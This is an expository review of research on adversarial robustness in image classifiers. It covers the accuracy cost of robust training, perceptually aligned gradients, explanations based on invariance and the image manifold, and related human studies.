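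These experiments are strong evidence that non-robust features exist in real images and that ordinary networks use them, but they don't show that every adversarial example depends on such features. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network can't learn the classes from them. So some of a network's vulnerability may come from its own errors, and removing those errors wouldn't necessarily reduce standard accuracy.

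### The cost in recent models

Robust networks have improved a great deal since 2019. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones to measure the remaining gap in accuracy. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The newest entries date from 2024.

The most informative comparison is with an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel matched 184 of the models to a baseline, but 94 of these baselines are proxies, taken from a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The table gives the average difference in standard accuracy, in percentage points.

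| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Gap, all matches | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, and the accuracy gap is about twice as large. This suggests that robustness reduces accuracy more when a classifier has to make finer distinctions. If so, the reduction would look small on Restricted ImageNet because its classes are broad.

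Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. He also reports a third, on CIFAR-10, that beats its baseline by 0.17 points. Both CIFAR-10 comparisons use proxy baselines. The third model's baseline has 40 layers and the robust model has 70, so an ordinary 70-layer network might well do better. The ImageNet baseline is an exact match, but Bunzel deliberately took the baselines for many ImageNet designs from an older training recipe when better ones were available. None of the three is convincing evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy.

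The averages may also understate the loss of standard accuracy in some cases, since about a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ had additional training data. On the other hand, they include many old and weak models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 45.8% at the same radius, with robust accuracy measured against a weaker attack. Better methods have therefore improved both kinds of accuracy, but ordinary networks still have higher standard accuracy, up to 99.5% in Bunzel's comparison.

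Scale alone may not bring robust accuracy close to that level. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and on the amount and quality of training data. Their best network reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack. They extrapolate that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that even approaching this limit would take an impractical amount of computing.

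They then showed people attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. The human study was small, so the figure is rough. But if it is approximately right, a radius of 8/255 is too large for some of these small, blurry pictures, and a classifier that always kept the original label would sometimes be wrong by human standards. Adversarial training at this radius may also teach networks some wrong labels, which could account for part of the loss in standard accuracy.

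## What the gradients and altered images of robust models show

Tsipras and colleagues support their third claim, that robustness also has a benefit, with three sets of pictures.

### Three sets of pictures

The first set shows input gradients as images. For MNIST, Tsipras et al. coloured positive values blue and negative values red. For CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled everything to between 0 and 1. They did no other processing. The gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. An appendix shows the gradients for ten randomly chosen pictures, so the effect doesn't depend on hand-picked examples.

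For the second set, they ran PGD with a large ε. The attack pushes a picture away from its correct label without aiming at any particular class. With an ordinary network, the result looks like a noisy copy of the original, but with a robust network it often looks like a picture of another class.

The third set blends the original x with the attacked picture x′:

(1 − t)x + t x′, as t goes from 0 to 1

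For robust networks, the blends look like plausible steps from one class to the other. Smooth transitions like these had mostly come from generative models, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, so one minimises what the other maximises. Adversarial training has the same structure, because PGD raises the loss and the weight updates lower it. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that this shared structure explains why the blends resemble GAN transitions, but they don't test it.

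They write that the altered pictures use a "much larger" ε than training did. This is true in most cases, but not all:

| Dataset | Norm | ε in training | ε for pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.016 | 0.125 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

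At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the robust MNIST network still labelled about 90% of attacked digits correctly, so for most digits the attack wouldn't even change the network's label. On Restricted ImageNet, by contrast, each pixel value could move by a quarter of its full range, which is enough to change what a picture shows. Tsipras and colleagues point out that training against such a strong adversary would be impossible. The altered pictures therefore show how a robust network behaves under changes much larger than those it was trained to withstand.

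### Shared invariances

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the pictures to invariance. A network whose loss stays small under every change within ε must be largely insensitive to those changes. People ignore them too, so robust training makes the network more like human vision in this respect.

The paper's linear classifiers show how adversarial training could make gradients less noisy. A linear classifier's loss depends on the input only through the weighted sum w·x, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is w multiplied by a single number. In the artificial task, ordinary training spreads this gradient over thousands of weak features, while adversarial training leaves only x₁. Adversarial training might similarly make a neural network ignore the many faint patterns that look like noise to a person and keep the few strong ones.

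But a model that shares one invariance with people may not share others. A network that gave every picture the same label would be completely unaffected by small changes and have nothing else in common with human vision. The explanation is plausible, but the paper offers only pictures as evidence of how similar robust models and human vision are. It has no numerical measure of alignment and no test with people. Tsipras and colleagues themselves call the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

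They cite one precedent that did include a small human study. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to have small input gradients by minimising

L(x, y; θ) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y; θ)‖²

The penalised network's gradients looked smoother and easier to interpret. The researchers then altered images of digits until a network gave a chosen wrong label, and asked 11 people which digit each image most resembled. On MNIST, people chose the network's wrong label for 16.4% of the images made with the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. On photographed house numbers, the difference was much smaller, at 46.3% compared with 40.0%.

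This precedent gives less support to the claim about adversarial training. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that adversarially trained networks had only slightly clearer gradients than ordinary ones, and they left those networks out of their human study. The improvement may have been small because they trained on a mixture of unmodified images and one-step attacks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues used PGD, a stronger attack.

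### A test with people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger experiment in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet and recruited 119 people online. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine classes.

The pictures were changed within an ℓ2 radius of up to 30, which is below the 40 that Tsipras and colleagues used. Random changes of that size barely affect what people see, and two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. People nearly always still chose the original class when the changes came from an ordinary network, but about 90% of answers at the largest radius were not the original class when the changes came from a network adversarially trained at a radius of 3.

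That figure alone doesn't show that the pictures resembled something else, because people had to choose a class even if they recognized nothing. But Gaziv and colleagues also altered pictures towards particular classes, and people then chose the intended class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Moving a picture the same distance towards a random photograph of the intended class had no such effect. This is strong evidence that robust networks can be used to find changes that are meaningful to people.

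The match was incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to be misled equally often. The effect on people also depended on the training radius, and was weaker when the changes came from a network trained at a radius of 1, the value Tsipras and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet. The experiment tested only altered pictures, so the claim that people can interpret the raw gradients still rests on visual inspection.

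### Robustness without adversarial training

The pictures might have reflected something peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, gave the phenomenon its name and looked for it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the picture:

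f̂(x) = E[f(x + u)], where u is normally distributed noise with variance σ² in each pixel value

A small change to x hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so the average can't change much either. The label therefore provably stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of x. In their main experiments, the underlying network was trained on images with random noise, not on adversarial examples.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with noise of σ = 0.5 and altered photographs towards chosen classes within an ℓ2 radius of 40. The results resembled those classes, as they did for an adversarially trained network. More noise produced more coherent pictures. At σ = 1 the pictures tended to show a single object, while at σ = 0.25 parts of the object were scattered across the picture. Kaur and colleagues judged all this by eye, and they chose which quantity to maximise partly because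 it gave better-looking pictures. Still, the difference from an ordinary network is large enough to suggest that the effect comes from robustness in general.

### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a more precise explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Most arrays of pixel values look like static. Natural images are thought to lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small step along this surface gives another natural-looking image, while a step off it adds what looks like noise.

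Let f be one of the classifier's outputs, and split its gradient into a part along the surface and a part ∇f_off pointing off it. For very small random noise u, the output changes by about ∇f·u, so the average squared change is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If the noise has only an off-surface component, u_off, the average squared change is proportional to ‖∇f_off‖² instead. Therefore

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≈ ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

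A classifier mostly ignores off-surface noise if and only if its gradient lies mostly along the surface. Such a gradient should look like a change from one natural image to another.

Robust training doesn't distinguish between changes along the surface and changes off it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification task explains why it affects them differently. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface, such as those that turn a cat into a dog, but it can ignore changes off the surface without losing accuracy on natural images. A penalty on the whole gradient should therefore remove the off-surface part first, and reduce accuracy only when it starts to remove the part along the surface.

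They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. To estimate the surface, they used a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell, while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

Srinivas and colleagues also measured how closely the classifier's gradient aligns with the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. They estimated this direction with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and compared it with the gradient using a similarity score that matches human judgments of images well. Alignment rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. On a small version of ImageNet, excessive robustness likewise reduced both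 alignment and accuracy.

The similarity score is an indirect measure because its match with human judgment was tested on images, not gradients. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training produces off-surface robustness. But their account, unlike simple invariance, predicts that too much robustness makes gradients less readable, and the measurements agree with this prediction.

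In the artificial task, robust training discards features that help to predict the label. According to Srinivas and colleagues, much of what robust training removes at first is instead sensitivity to changes that natural images don't contain, and losing this doesn't reduce accuracy. Both could happen in the same network. If so, readable gradients are weak evidence that a network has discarded useful non-robust features.

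### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks on unaltered pictures only. For each picture and each class c, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓf_c(x), g_c(x))

Here f_c is the network's output for class c, and g_c is a direction that should make the picture look more like that class. The penalty is zero when the input gradient of f_c points the same way as g_c, whatever their lengths.

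They tried several choices of g_c. A simple one points from the picture to the average of all training pictures in the class. A better-founded one uses the identity

∇ₓ log p(c | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | c) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

which follows from Bayes' rule. A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, in percent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

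| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned with class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned with diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Aligning the gradients produces robustness, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off. The diffusion version lost 15 points of standard accuracy, more than either kind of adversarial training did. It did better with little data. On STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures, it was more robust than adversarial training and had higher standard accuracy, 74.79% against about 55%. Ordinary training still gave the highest standard accuracy there, at 82.60%.

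The penalty can also supplement adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues added it to a variant called TRADES, and standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.04% to 84.59% while ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78%. But when they added it to plain ℓ2 adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by 0.91 points and standard accuracy fell by 1.25.

It is less clear that human-like gradients make these networks robust. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye. The class average is a blurry target, yet it produced most of the ℓ2 robustness. Perhaps any target that varies smoothly from picture to picture would help by stopping the network from reacting to tiny details.

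### How far the resemblance goes

All these experiments start from a photograph or a similar seed, or measure gradients at one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked what else a network accepts. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until the network assigned the picture to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times for each class and estimated the number of dimensions in which the accepted pictures vary. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, their main estimate is

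(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and the number of directions if it is spread equally.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. By this measure, the natural pictures in a class vary in about 10 dimensions, while the pictures that an ordinary network accepted varied in about 3,060. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robust networks still accept with high confidence exponentially many pictures that people would reject.

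Most of the accepted pictures look like noise. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, similar to some of those Tsipras and colleagues trained, none of the samples shown was recognisable. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, the three classes with the lowest dimensions (between 80 and 140).

The method itself probably produces part of the relationship between robustness and dimension. If a network accepts random noise after only a tiny change, the accepted picture is still almost entirely random noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. A robust network requires a larger change, which leaves less of the noise. Stopping at 90% confidence may also make the pictures less recognisable. When Gaziv and colleagues started from noise and used the full radius of 30, people chose the intended class about 70% of the time, although for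 some classes the pictures were often unconvincing. But the accepted noise still limits the claim about human-like vision, because a robust network that can turn a photograph into something people recognise as another class can also be confident about pictures in which they would see nothing.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) puts the resemblance to practical use. It uses robust networks' features to make counterfactual explanations, which change a picture in recognisable ways until another classifier changes its label. The resemblance may also reduce privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found across 13 training conditions that attackers could generally reconstruct recognisable faces from the private training data more often when the classifier was more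 robust, and suggests aligned gradients as a possible reason.
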